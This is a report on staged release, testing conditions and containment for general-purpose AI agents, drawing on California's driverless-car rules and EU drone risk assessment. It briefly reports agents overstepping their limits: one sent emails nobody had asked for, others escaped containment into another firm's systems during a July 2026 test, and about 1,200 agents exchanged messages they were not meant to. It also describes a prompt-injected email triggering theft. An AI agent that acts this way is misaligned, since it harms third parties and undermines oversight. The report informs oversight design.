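# Staged release and testing conditions for general-purpose AI agents

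## What testing conditions are, and why general-purpose agents strain them

A testing condition is a requirement that a developer must meet before or during the test or release of a system that could affect outsiders. Regulators set such conditions for driverless cars and drones, which share streets and airspace with people who had no part in building them. The conditions specify who may test, where, under whose supervision, and over what communication link. AI companies now sell software agents that act in other shared places, such as websites, bank accounts, and other firms' servers, which raises the question of whether the same conditions could also apply to them. But the rules for road tests depend, more than they first appear to, on the test having a physical location, and software agents have no comparable location.

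### From an instruction to someone else's computer

An AI agent consists of an AI model and a harness. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes the harness as the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent pursues a task by acting on computer systems. A *general-purpose AI agent* has enough tools to pursue many kinds of task, from managing online accounts to coordinating travel.

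Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, illustrate the mechanism with a small errand. A user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The harness passes this request to the model, which outputs a call to a tool that lists recent transactions. The harness runs the call against the bank's system and adds the result to the model's context. The model then outputs a call to the payment tool, with a name and an amount taken from the list rather than typed by the user. The harness executes that call too, and money leaves the account. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete. If the model picked the wrong transaction, the money went to the wrong person and the user has to get it back.

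An agent can go wrong in this way without being attacked. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent the owner emails that nobody had asked for. This was an *unsanctioned action*, meaning one that an agent's instructions or test conditions did not authorise.

### Why anyone tests in public

A closed test site contains only what its designers put into it, so a car or an agent that has stopped making mistakes there may still make them elsewhere. For driving, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every conceivable situation, so a test track covers only the ones somebody thought of. AI models are mostly tested on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points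 out that these tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Real office work is connected to other work, involves other people, and may change its goal halfway through. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the main weakness of generalist agents is that errors compound over a long task as tools time out and websites change their layout. Tests that use a frozen copy of a website leave out those layout changes.

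How much closed tests mislead is in dispute, but one estimate is large. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on agents used inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the in-house tasks were about nine minutes long at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after the OpenAI figure was adjusted in the agents' favour. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam is a commentator interpreting company data, and part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A large gap remains after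 allowing for that. The comparison concerns usefulness, not harm, but an agent that fails more often outside the test suite may well misbehave more often there too.

So testers use an *open environment*, a setting such as a public road or the live internet that they do not control and where their tests can affect outsiders. For agents, the equivalent of a road test is a *live-internet test*, in which the tester deliberately gives the agent access to the real internet. Such tests are informative because they involve people and systems that nobody arranged, but those people are also the ones harmed when a test goes badly. Each of them is a *third party*, a person or organisation that a test can affect and that has not agreed to take part. Examples are the site owner who received the emails and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of a test car.

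### Four kinds of condition

*Permission* settles who must approve a test or a release, and on what evidence, as California does with its permits for driverless cars.

*Location* is where the system may operate. For a car, this means roads, districts, weather and hours. For an agent, the equivalent is its *operating limits*, which specify the permitted systems, accounts, actions, sums, users and times. A guide to pilot contracts on the legal site Mondaq gives the example of a purchasing agent that may draft orders below a set dollar amount but may not approve or send them until a human authorises it.

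*Supervision* determines who watches the system and can step in. In an automated vehicle, the supervisor may sit in the driver's seat. If the seat is empty, a *remote assistant* can do part of the job by advising the vehicle or giving it new goals from a distance, without driving it. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines terms for automated driving, describes a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

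*Communication* covers the link between the system and the people responsible for it. The link carries the assistant's view of the bag and the instruction to proceed. It can also carry an order to stop or a report that something has gone wrong.

These conditions depend on one another. A permit has to specify where the car may operate, and a remote assistant needs a working link to the car. Sometimes the link will fail, or the car will meet a situation that neither it nor the assistant can resolve. The car then needs a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that a system falls back to when it cannot or should not continue. For a car, this is a safe stop. How much a supervisor has to know also depends on the location, since someone who watches cars in one district can learn its difficult junctions.

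In a *staged release*, the developer gives a system more users, access or autonomy in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. A *stage gate* is the decision point between two stages, together with the evidence a system needs to pass it. A developer may set out that evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Mondaq's guide describes a modest commercial version, in which the contract can forbid the provider to widen the agent's uses, access, integrations or autonomy without the customer's written approval, and the move from pilot to deployment should not be automatic.

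*Containment*, which comes before the first gate, is the set of technical and organisational barriers that keep a system under test from affecting anything outside the test. A fenced track is enough for a car, but an agent's barriers are largely software, and agents can find ways around software. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they reached another company's systems during an internal security test. Early stages rely almost entirely on containment. Later stages gradually reduce it and rely more on permission, location, supervision and communication. A leak at an early stage is therefore serious, because it puts the system into an open environment before anyone has approved that, set limits for it or arranged supervision.

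### What a domain does for a car

A car's location condition is based on its *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, area, weather and hours, for which its maker designed the automated driving. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles an hour. The ODD also separates the top two of SAE's six levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives with varying amounts of help. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the vehicle stays inside its domain. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the current example. A Level 5 system has no such domain limit and can drive anywhere in its region of the world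 that a typically skilled human reasonably could. It would still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, because a human could not keep driving either.

A regulator learns little from a vehicle's level of driving automation without knowing the domain it is designed to operate in. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have counted as Level 4 for decades, yet SAE International notes that a Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much more technically demanding than these shuttles.

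No one expects an operational design domain (ODD) to list every condition. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the international standard for writing ODDs, distinguishes the conditions a vehicle is designed for from those it will meet where it is deployed, and states that in all practical cases the first will not cover all of the second. It therefore calls for an objectively defined boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. SAE International adds that Level 3 and Level 4 systems monitor their own limits and do not engage outside them. The description of the road can therefore be incomplete, provided that someone can write down the boundary and the vehicle can detect when it is leaving and stop safely.

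### An agent with no fixed domain

The operating conditions of a general-purpose agent are hard to define because companies sell it for tasks that nobody has listed. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule about a payment tool. If the rule allows payments, an instruction hidden in an email could set off a theft while the agent is only summarising an inbox. If the rule forbids them, the agent can't make legitimate refunds. Ordinary programs avoid this dilemma because their developers know what the program is for when they write the rules. The only purpose fixed in advance for a general-purpose agent is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to yield a useful rule. Tiffany and colleagues therefore generate new rules for each task. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead proposes extending the operational design domain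 (ODD) to AI systems in general, and says that most audits ignore the operating envelope.

The conditions a general-purpose agent should be able to handle are harder to define than those for a Level 5 self-driving car. The car would do one kind of task, driving on roads, and the ordinary human driver is the standard for which conditions count as manageable. There is no comparable human standard for an agent that does the accounts and then edits a server's configuration.

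A car is also in one place at a time, whereas an agent can hold open sessions with a bank, a mail provider and a code repository at once, and its supervisor has to follow all three. Driving software is as easy to copy as an agent, but each copy needs a car to run in, and a regulator can count cars. Another copy of an agent needs only computing time. Copies can also interact, so evidence about one is a poor guide to how a thousand will behave. In the July test, roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were exchanging messages, and Homeland Security Newswire concludes that testing agents singly can miss what they accomplish together.

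Model updates strain the stage gates in particular, because evidence from one stage supports the next only if the system is still much the same, and agents change quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated share of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, and for two-to-four-hour tasks from 23% to 46%. The October rates also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November, shows a similar picture outside the company. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week,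 but it relays another outlet, so the figure warrants caution. The models do worse where success is harder to check. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

When driving software is updated, earlier test results may also be out of date, but the driving domain stays the same, so engineers can retest the new version at the same junctions. An update to an agent, however, may enable it to do tasks that no earlier test included.

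A developer can still draw a boundary. Mondaq's purchasing agent has a domain nearly as definite as the military base, with a dollar threshold in place of the base's speed limit. But its domain is definite because somebody gave it one job, and customers buy a general-purpose agent so they don't have to limit it to one job. The developer could instead leave the tasks open and limit only what the agent can access. That would usefully keep it away from accounts and systems it doesn't need, but it would not have helped in the refund case, where the legitimate task and the theft used the same payment tool on the same account.

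## How California licenses driverless cars

Driverless cars operate in a fixed domain, unlike general-purpose agents, and California bases its licensing on that domain. A 2012 state law allowed test cars on public roads. In 2014 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for tests with a human driver, and in April 2018 it began to allow tests without one. By June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Permit holders logged more than nine million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025, nearly half of them driverless.

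On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted the largest revision of its autonomous-vehicle rules since 2018. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers trials on public roads, and its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers operation after the trials. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), calls the revised rules the most comprehensive in the nation. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies, and the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the commission's separate requirements did not change.

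### Three permits, in order

The California DMV requires a company to test its vehicle under controlled conditions before testing it on public roads. These conditions must simulate each intended operational design domain (ODD) as closely as practicable. The company itself must reasonably conclude that the vehicle is safe to operate in each ODD, and must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It can then apply for a drivered testing permit, which requires a test driver in the driver's seat. A driverless testing permit lets the company leave that seat empty. Test cars may carry members of the public, but the company may not charge them. A deployment permit allows operation outside a test programme. Testing permits last two years, while a deployment permit has no expiry date.

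The 2018 rules did not make companies climb through these permits by mileage. The new ones do, with the following minimums in miles that the vehicles drive themselves on public roads:

| Vehicle | Before driverless testing | Further miles before driverless deployment | Before changing a driverless testing permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (top speed of 25 mph) | 10,000 with a driver | 10,000 without | 10,000 with a driver |
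| Light (up to 10,000 pounds) | 50,000 with a driver | 50,000 without | 25,000 with a driver |
| Heavy (above 10,000 pounds) | 500,000 with a driver | 500,000 without | 250,000 with a driver |

Inside Global Tech calculates that a light vehicle therefore needs at least 100,000 miles before it can enter driverless service, and a heavy one needs a million. Companies with heavy trucks may drive up to 80% of each total in other states if they file the reports California would have required.

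The miles are counted across a company's whole fleet, so fifty cars could reach 50,000 by driving 1,000 miles each. They must cover the whole ODD, which stops a company from collecting them all on one easy road. Fatal crashes are far too rare for 50,000 miles to show how often a car would cause one, but mileage is only part of the evidence. An applicant for driverless testing also submits a year's record of system failures, collisions and hard braking. The DMV may ask for more, and may refuse the permit even if the company has reached the required mileage.

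### The safety case

Every application to the California DMV for a new permit must describe a safety case. The case must show that the company's engineering has kept the driving system from posing an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The evidence must cover functional safety (what happens when a part fails), "safety of the intended function" (mistakes the system makes when nothing is broken), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety.

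The DMV then lists 14 elements for the description, from the design of the system to the company's response after a crash. For example, a company that uses remote assistants must give the average and maximum delay on the link between assistant and vehicle, and describe how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. The element on testing may explain how the company's methods cover both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Nobody can list the unknown ones, so this part of the case has to depend on how the company searches for them. A company may leave out an element that does not apply if it explains why.

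The DMV reviews the substance of the safety case and may consult outside experts, which goes well beyond federal practice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has for nearly a decade invited companies to submit safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary, and the agency does not approve or comment on them. According to Inside Global Tech, companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. Some commenters objected that California's definition of a safety case goes further than industry standards such as UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the objection.

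According to the same analysis, the DMV never defines "unreasonable risk". It must approve a testing application that is "sufficient", and it decides what is sufficient. Applicants have no target failure rate, so the outcome is hard to predict. But a regulator with a fixed checklist would have to license a company that met every requirement and still looked dangerous.

### Changes that reopen the permit

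A permit covers a stated operation, and a company that wants to change the operation may have to apply again. For driverless testing, the California DMV lists seven changes that require a company to submit a modification. Four are changes to the level of automation, the type of road, the geographic area, and the days or hours of operation. The other three are adding a make or model of vehicle, raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, and removing or altering a restriction on the permit.

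The application fee is only $70, but a company must first test a light vehicle for 25,000 miles with a driver. For example, a company that already runs driverless cars by day must complete this testing before it can apply to run them at night. The application must also include a safety case. The requirements for a change under a deployment permit are nearly the same, but the California DMV accepts 25,000 miles of testing with or without a driver, and the company may not put the change on the road until the DMV approves it.

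New driving software is not on either list, so an ordinary update, on the same roads at the same hours, does not by itself require another 25,000 miles. Companies still state the software version of each test vehicle when they apply, and a company with a deployment permit certifies that it will update the software when safety or a change in traffic law requires it. The DMV can also suspend a deployment permit immediately if the vehicles have autonomous functions that the company did not disclose.

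This works fairly well for cars because a new version still does the same job. A regulator who copied the list for AI agents would miss model updates, the change that matters most for agents.

### Where and when the car may drive

A company applying to test driverless cars must declare the car's operational design domain (ODD) to the California DMV. It must also list the commonly occurring conditions in which the car cannot drive itself reliably, including weather, traffic, road features and areas beyond a mapped boundary. The company must explain how it recognises weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition, and describe the mechanism for safely leaving autonomous mode if the car meets conditions outside its ODD.

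The California DMV requires more for deployment. The company must certify that it has designed the vehicles to be incapable of operating autonomously outside the ODD, and it must describe how they react if they end up outside it. The second requirement is needed because conditions can change during a trip, for example when fog comes down on a clear road. Acceptable reactions include handing control to a human, stopping automatically, and continuing to drive until the car reaches a safe place to stop.

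The company must also write to the local authorities wherever it will test driverless cars. The letter gives the ODD, every public road in the jurisdiction that the cars will use, the starting date, the days and times of testing, the number and types of vehicles, and a person to contact. At least ten business days before testing starts, the company must give police and fire services the web address of a plan that explains how to approach a car, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power and move it off the road. These provisions inform officials who can speak for the third parties on those streets, though they do not let a city veto the testing. A tester who lets an agent browse the web often cannot know in advance whose sites it will visit, so it is not obvious whom to notify.

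Heavy trucks face tighter limits than cars on where they can drive. Without a driver, they may use only specified routes that are legal for their size, weight and load. They must stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as freight hubs, distribution centres and charging stations. If an emergency closes the route, the person who picks another must not rely only on a consumer map service, which might not show where a truck of that size can legally go.

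### The people who watch and step in

The test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately. The company gives each test driver's name to the California DMV, which issues a permit. A candidate must have held a valid licence for three years with no more than one violation point, and must not have had a drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Training includes recovery from hazardous situations, and the company must adapt it to the driver's experience and the maturity of the technology. These requirements do not guarantee that the driver will pay attention. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a test driver at the wheel.

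A remote driver does the same job from elsewhere, steering, braking and accelerating in real time. The requirements are therefore similar, with a DMV permit, a three-year licence and comparable limits on violations. The company must state which driving tasks it may assign to remote drivers and under what circumstances, and explain how it prevents fatigue.

A remote assistant, who does not drive the car, needs a valid driving licence but does not need to have held it for three years or to have a DMV permit. Assistants must be trained and certified for each type of request the company assigns them. Like remote drivers, they must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop, keep it immobile and follow first responders' instructions.

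Advice is not always less dangerous than steering, though the lower standard for assistants is based on that assumption. In SAE International's example of the empty bag, the outcome depended on the assistant's judgement.

The rules also leave staffing largely to the companies. A company must describe how it works out how many assistants must be available at a given time, but the DMV sets no minimum per car. The California State Assembly says the DMV accepts foreign driving licences, so remote staff can work from outside the United States. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, while remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit.

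### The link, and the people who need to reach it

Supervising a driverless car depends on a working communication link. The California DMV requires a link that lets the car ask for and receive help and that reports the car's location and status. The company must continuously monitor both the car and the link, using a system that includes a redundant network. Cars that carry passengers must also have a way for passengers and staff to talk to each other.

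The DMV requires a company to explain how it would handle a failed link, but doesn't prescribe a single response. The company must describe its backups, what the driving system can do alone when the connection fails or weakens, how the company deals with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, and which staff do what. It must also explain how the car would make a controlled stop after a failure so serious that the system could not reach a minimal risk condition normally. This flexibility makes sense because a self-driving car that loses its connection on a motorway may be safer continuing to the next exit than stopping where it is.

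A minimal risk condition protects the passengers and reduces the risk of a crash, but a stopped car can still block an ambulance. The rules therefore separately define *vehicle immobilization*, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to drive it away or retrieve it. San Francisco had complained about such stops for years. In January 2023 its county transportation authority reported a series of emergency calls about driverless cars obstructing traffic, in some cases apparently for hours.

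The state legislature responded in 2024 by passing AB 1777, which the new rules put into effect. From 1 July 2026, companies that test or deploy light driverless vehicles must keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and have someone who knows the car's situation answer it within 30 seconds. An official standing next to the car must also be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds through a voice device.

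Officials can also send the company an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but there is no deadline for the cars to leave the area.

### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut on 20 December 2025 exposed serious weaknesses in the arrangements then in place. Traffic signals went out across San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. One call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, more than a hundred times the limit that now applies. The mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dead signals better.

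Work on the 30-second rule began before the blackout. The legislature had passed AB 1777 the year before, and the DMV had formally proposed its regulations in April 2025. In the blackout, one cause stopped many cars at once. A support centre with enough staff for an ordinary Saturday may be far too small when every signal in the city fails, and a company can drive many test miles without encountering such a failure. The DMV now requires companies to report whether several of their cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of one another, which will at least make such clusters visible afterwards. Copies of an AI agent that run on the same model could similarly fail together.

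### Cruise and the graduated restrictions

Before 2026 the DMV could act against a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it had done so to just two companies. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that the software could misread a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The driving system then shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV took away the company's permit and restored it the following year on condition that a safety driver was present.

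The other company was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, days after the Public Utilities Commission approved Cruise's expansion to round-the-clock commercial service, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut down the whole service but had no legal power to order anything less, so it negotiated, and Cruise voluntarily cut its fleet by 50%.

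On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later ended the taxi service.

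The new rules give the California DMV legal power to impose the kind of restrictions agreed in August 2023. It can now reduce the number of cars a company runs each day in a given area, shrink the ODD, shorten the hours, or require a test driver or support person on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose a restriction immediately. To have the restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. In effect, a company can now move back a stage without losing its permit, and a regulator with milder measures available is more likely to use them early.

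It is less clear that the new rules would have prevented the October crash. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of dangerous encounters but doesn't improve the software in the remaining cars, and Cruise had already agreed to halve its fleet when the crash happened. The rules help more with the dispute over the video, which was about honesty. The California DMV may suspend a deployment permit at once if a company misrepresents safety information, and it can demand video and other records after an incident. But the rules still leave a gap, because they require each car to preserve sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened afterward.

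### What companies now have to report

For years the main public measure of a test programme was the disengagement report. A disengagement occurred when a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required a person to take over. Companies with testing permits reported their disengagements and mileage once a year. The count depended on the driver as well as the car, since a company that told its drivers to intervene early would report more disengagements than a less cautious competitor. The measure also suited driverless cars poorly, because they have nobody on board to take over.

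The California DMV has dropped the disengagement report and now collects several narrower measures from test programmes every month:

- System failures, meaning each occasion when a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. The company must report the event even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed.
- Immobilizations, with the place, the length of the stop, how someone moved the car, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle.
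- Hard braking, defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour) with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
- The miles that each vehicle drove in autonomous mode.

Companies with deployment permits report quarterly on failures, immobilizations and miles driven, but not on hard braking. Crash reports follow the federal format, and California will keep requiring them even if the federal government stops.

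Braking is on the list because a car that brakes sharply for no good reason risks being hit from behind. Rear-end collisions accounted for 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes in the DMV's reports from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. NHTSA also investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking. Each report must name the type of object that triggered the braking, and "no recognized object" is one option.

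The new measures are harder to distort than disengagements, and the DMV can use monthly mileage to turn the counts into rates. But companies report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more, which excludes many city streets. And if a test driver takes over because properly working software is about to make a poor choice, the event may not count as a malfunction, although it would have counted as a disengagement.

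### Objections, and what has happened since

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority. The California State Assembly objects that the notice carries no set penalty and that nobody knows what the DMV will do with it. A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and may lose their licence after enough violations. The DMV can follow up a notice with a demand for information, and it could restrict a manufacturer for repeated violations, but no number of notices automatically triggers either step.

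The process for getting notices to the DMV is also weak. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send the DMV a copy. After a traffic stop, however, the officer leaves the notice in the car and the DMV relies on the company under investigation to forward it, which is surprising given what happened with Cruise.

The loudest opposition concerns heavy trucks. The earlier rules excluded any truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, are suing the DMV for letting companies apply for permits to test and deploy heavy driverless trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The suit had not stopped the permits by mid-August. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) names Aurora and Kodiak among the first companies approved to test.

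Inside Global Tech suggests that some requirements, such as the voice device and the cabin light that shows when the car is driving itself, may regulate vehicle design, which is NHTSA's responsibility. Federal law could then override them. California would lose part of its communication condition, but the mileage and ODD conditions would not be affected.

The notices carry no penalties, but the state has begun to introduce some. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reported on 3 October 2026 that a new rule penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The rule is probably Senate Bill 1246, though this is unconfirmed. The 30-minute threshold is long for an emergency, since a company whose car held up an ambulance for 20 minutes would not be fined, although the DMV could still cut the company's fleet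 or operating hours.

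## Drones and other regimes that set conditions by the risk of each operation

California's permits require a company to declare one operational design domain and test its car there. That suits a taxi service that covers the same streets. But a drone company may inspect a power line over farmland in the morning and photograph a city roof in the afternoon, and the same drone poses a different danger to people below on each flight. European regulators therefore assess the operation, meaning a particular aircraft flown in a particular way over a particular kind of place.

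EU law sorts drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights are low-risk and need no prior authorisation. "Certified" flights, which include any that carry people, come under rules like those for crewed aircraft. "Specific" flights fall between the two, and the operator generally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. Operators usually get one by completing a *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the current version, SORA 2.5, in its *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

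### From a flight to an assurance level

The method in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) starts from a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which is meant to keep drones no more dangerous to third parties than crewed aviation. It also has separate targets for mid-air collisions. The assessment uses all these targets to determine how reliable the operation has to be.

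The *ground risk class* runs from 1 to 10 and depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density beneath it. Most density bands cover areas ten times as crowded as the band below and add one point. The operator may subtract points for precautions, such as flying where nearly everyone is indoors or fitting a parachute to make a crash less deadly. If the final class is above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.

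The *air risk class*, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. Class a covers places where crewed aircraft almost never fly, such as parts of northern Sweden. In the other classes, a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and this must perform better in higher classes.

A table combines the two classes into a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL), from I to VI. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safeguards, which cover matters such as maintenance, crew fatigue and the radio link. Each safeguard is rated on how well it works and on how well the operator has proved that it works, and the lower rating counts. If the only evidence is the operator's own statement, even an excellent safeguard rates as low.

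### One flight, worked through

Suppose a company wants to inspect a power line that runs past several villages. Its fixed-wing drone has a wingspan of 2.5 metres, weighs 20 kilograms and can reach 30 metres a second. It will fly up to 100 metres above the ground, out of its pilot's sight. The route is invented, but the drone's size and speed come from an example in EASA's guidance.

The company first works out how much space the flight needs. A *contingency volume* surrounds the planned route, and if the drone strays into it, the crew can still bring it back. EASA's formula allows 7 metres for position and map errors, 30 metres for a one-second reaction and 159 metres for turning round, a total of 196 metres on each side. A similar calculation raises the ceiling from 100 metres to about 150.

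Beyond that is the *ground risk buffer*, where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. A drone that glides 20 metres for every metre it descends could travel 2,990 metres from that ceiling after an emergency system cuts its engine. If the system also sets the control surfaces to prevent gliding, a 151-metre buffer is enough. The buffer's width matters because the company must use the highest population density anywhere under the route, the contingency volume or the buffer, and a buffer three kilometres wide might include a town.

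With the narrow buffer, the most crowded stretch has 300 people per square kilometre, which gives this drone a ground risk class of 5. Most of those people are usually indoors, and a drone under 25 kilograms is unlikely to break through a roof, so the company subtracts a point, for a final class of 4. If the airspace is class b, this makes the flight SAIL III instead of SAIL IV.

At SAIL III, the company must meet one of the 17 safeguards at the high level, nine at medium and six at low. It does not have to demonstrate the remaining one, which concerns design standards for essential components. The high-level safeguard covers operating procedures, which the authority or a body it designates must verify. The authority also audits the company before the first flight, and the company must set the crew's working and rest hours.

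The following cases show how the requirements for the same drone change when it flies elsewhere. All are set in class b airspace, and the three outside the fenced range include the deduction for people being indoors.

| Where it flies | People per square kilometre | Final ground risk class | SAIL | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced range | No outsiders | 1 | II | Designer's statement |
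| Past villages | 300 | 4 | III | Designer's statement |
| Suburb | 4,000 | 5 | IV | Verification report from EASA |
| City centre | 20,000 | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |

### The people next door

The calculation so far covers only the area where the drone should stay, even if it crashes. A drone that stops responding could travel further, so the company must also assess the neighbouring area. This extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the power-line drone, 30 metres a second for 180 seconds gives 5.4 kilometres. The company uses the average population density of this area, since a runaway drone could go in any direction. Some spots may be much more crowded than the average, so the company must also check for large gatherings within one kilometre of the operating area.

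EASA requires only low containment for this drone at SAIL III if the neighbouring area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre, most people there are indoors, and no nearby gathering exceeds 40,000. One way to meet the low standard is to show that the drone would leave its operating area less than once in 1,000 flight hours. The crew or an automatic system must also end the flight immediately if the drone does leave. Medium containment also requires that no single failure can carry the drone beyond the ground risk buffer, which usually calls for an independent shutdown system or a tether. High containment lowers the permitted rate of departures from the operating area to one in 10,000 flight hours, and EASA itself must verify the design.

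A lower SAIL can mean stricter containment. At SAIL II, the same drone beside the same area would need medium containment, because its operator has proved less about the drone's reliability. A drone flown on a fenced range next to a city might therefore need stronger containment than one with better-proven reliability flown past villages. Early tests of AI agents might likewise need stronger containment if an otherwise isolated test network has a route to the internet.

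### Flight hours as evidence

A drone's designer can use test flights as evidence for several safeguards. The minimum is 30 hours without a failure for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. These figures come from a standard statistical rule. If a drone loses control at an average rate of λ times an hour, the chance of flying T hours without a loss of control is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After 3,000 hours without a loss, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that the drone loses control less than once per 1,000 hours. To meet the target of one death per million hours, fewer than one in a thousand of those losses may kill someone on the ground, so the risk depends heavily on how many people are below.

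The test hours must cover the full range of conditions in the planned operation. California's test miles, unlike these hours, do not correspond to any stated failure rate. EASA does not consider the statistical approach feasible from SAIL IV upwards, where the same progression would require at least 30,000 hours without a failure.

Operators can also use their flight hours to expand step by step. In EASA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without losing control, it could be allowed to fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, with all other conditions unchanged. It must show that the more crowded areas bring no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them, and that any changes to the drone do not undermine the earlier evidence.

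An authority can issue an authorisation for generic locations, without the operator naming each site in advance, if the operator shows that its procedures will set the right operating areas and buffers wherever it flies. The authority then approves a method for choosing sites, which is closer to what a general-purpose agent would need than a list of sites.

The method would be hard to copy for agents in other respects. It counts only deaths, partly because deaths are clearly defined and rarely go unreported. It leaves out privacy, cybersecurity and damage to critical infrastructure, which are among the more likely harms from an agent. It also relies on population maps, and no comparable map shows how many people depend on a given server.

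Fleets are another weak point. The current version does not cover collisions between two drones, although it advises operators who fly several drones together to look for failures that could affect all the drones. The San Francisco blackout caused that kind of failure among Waymo's cars.

### Flying out of sight in the United States

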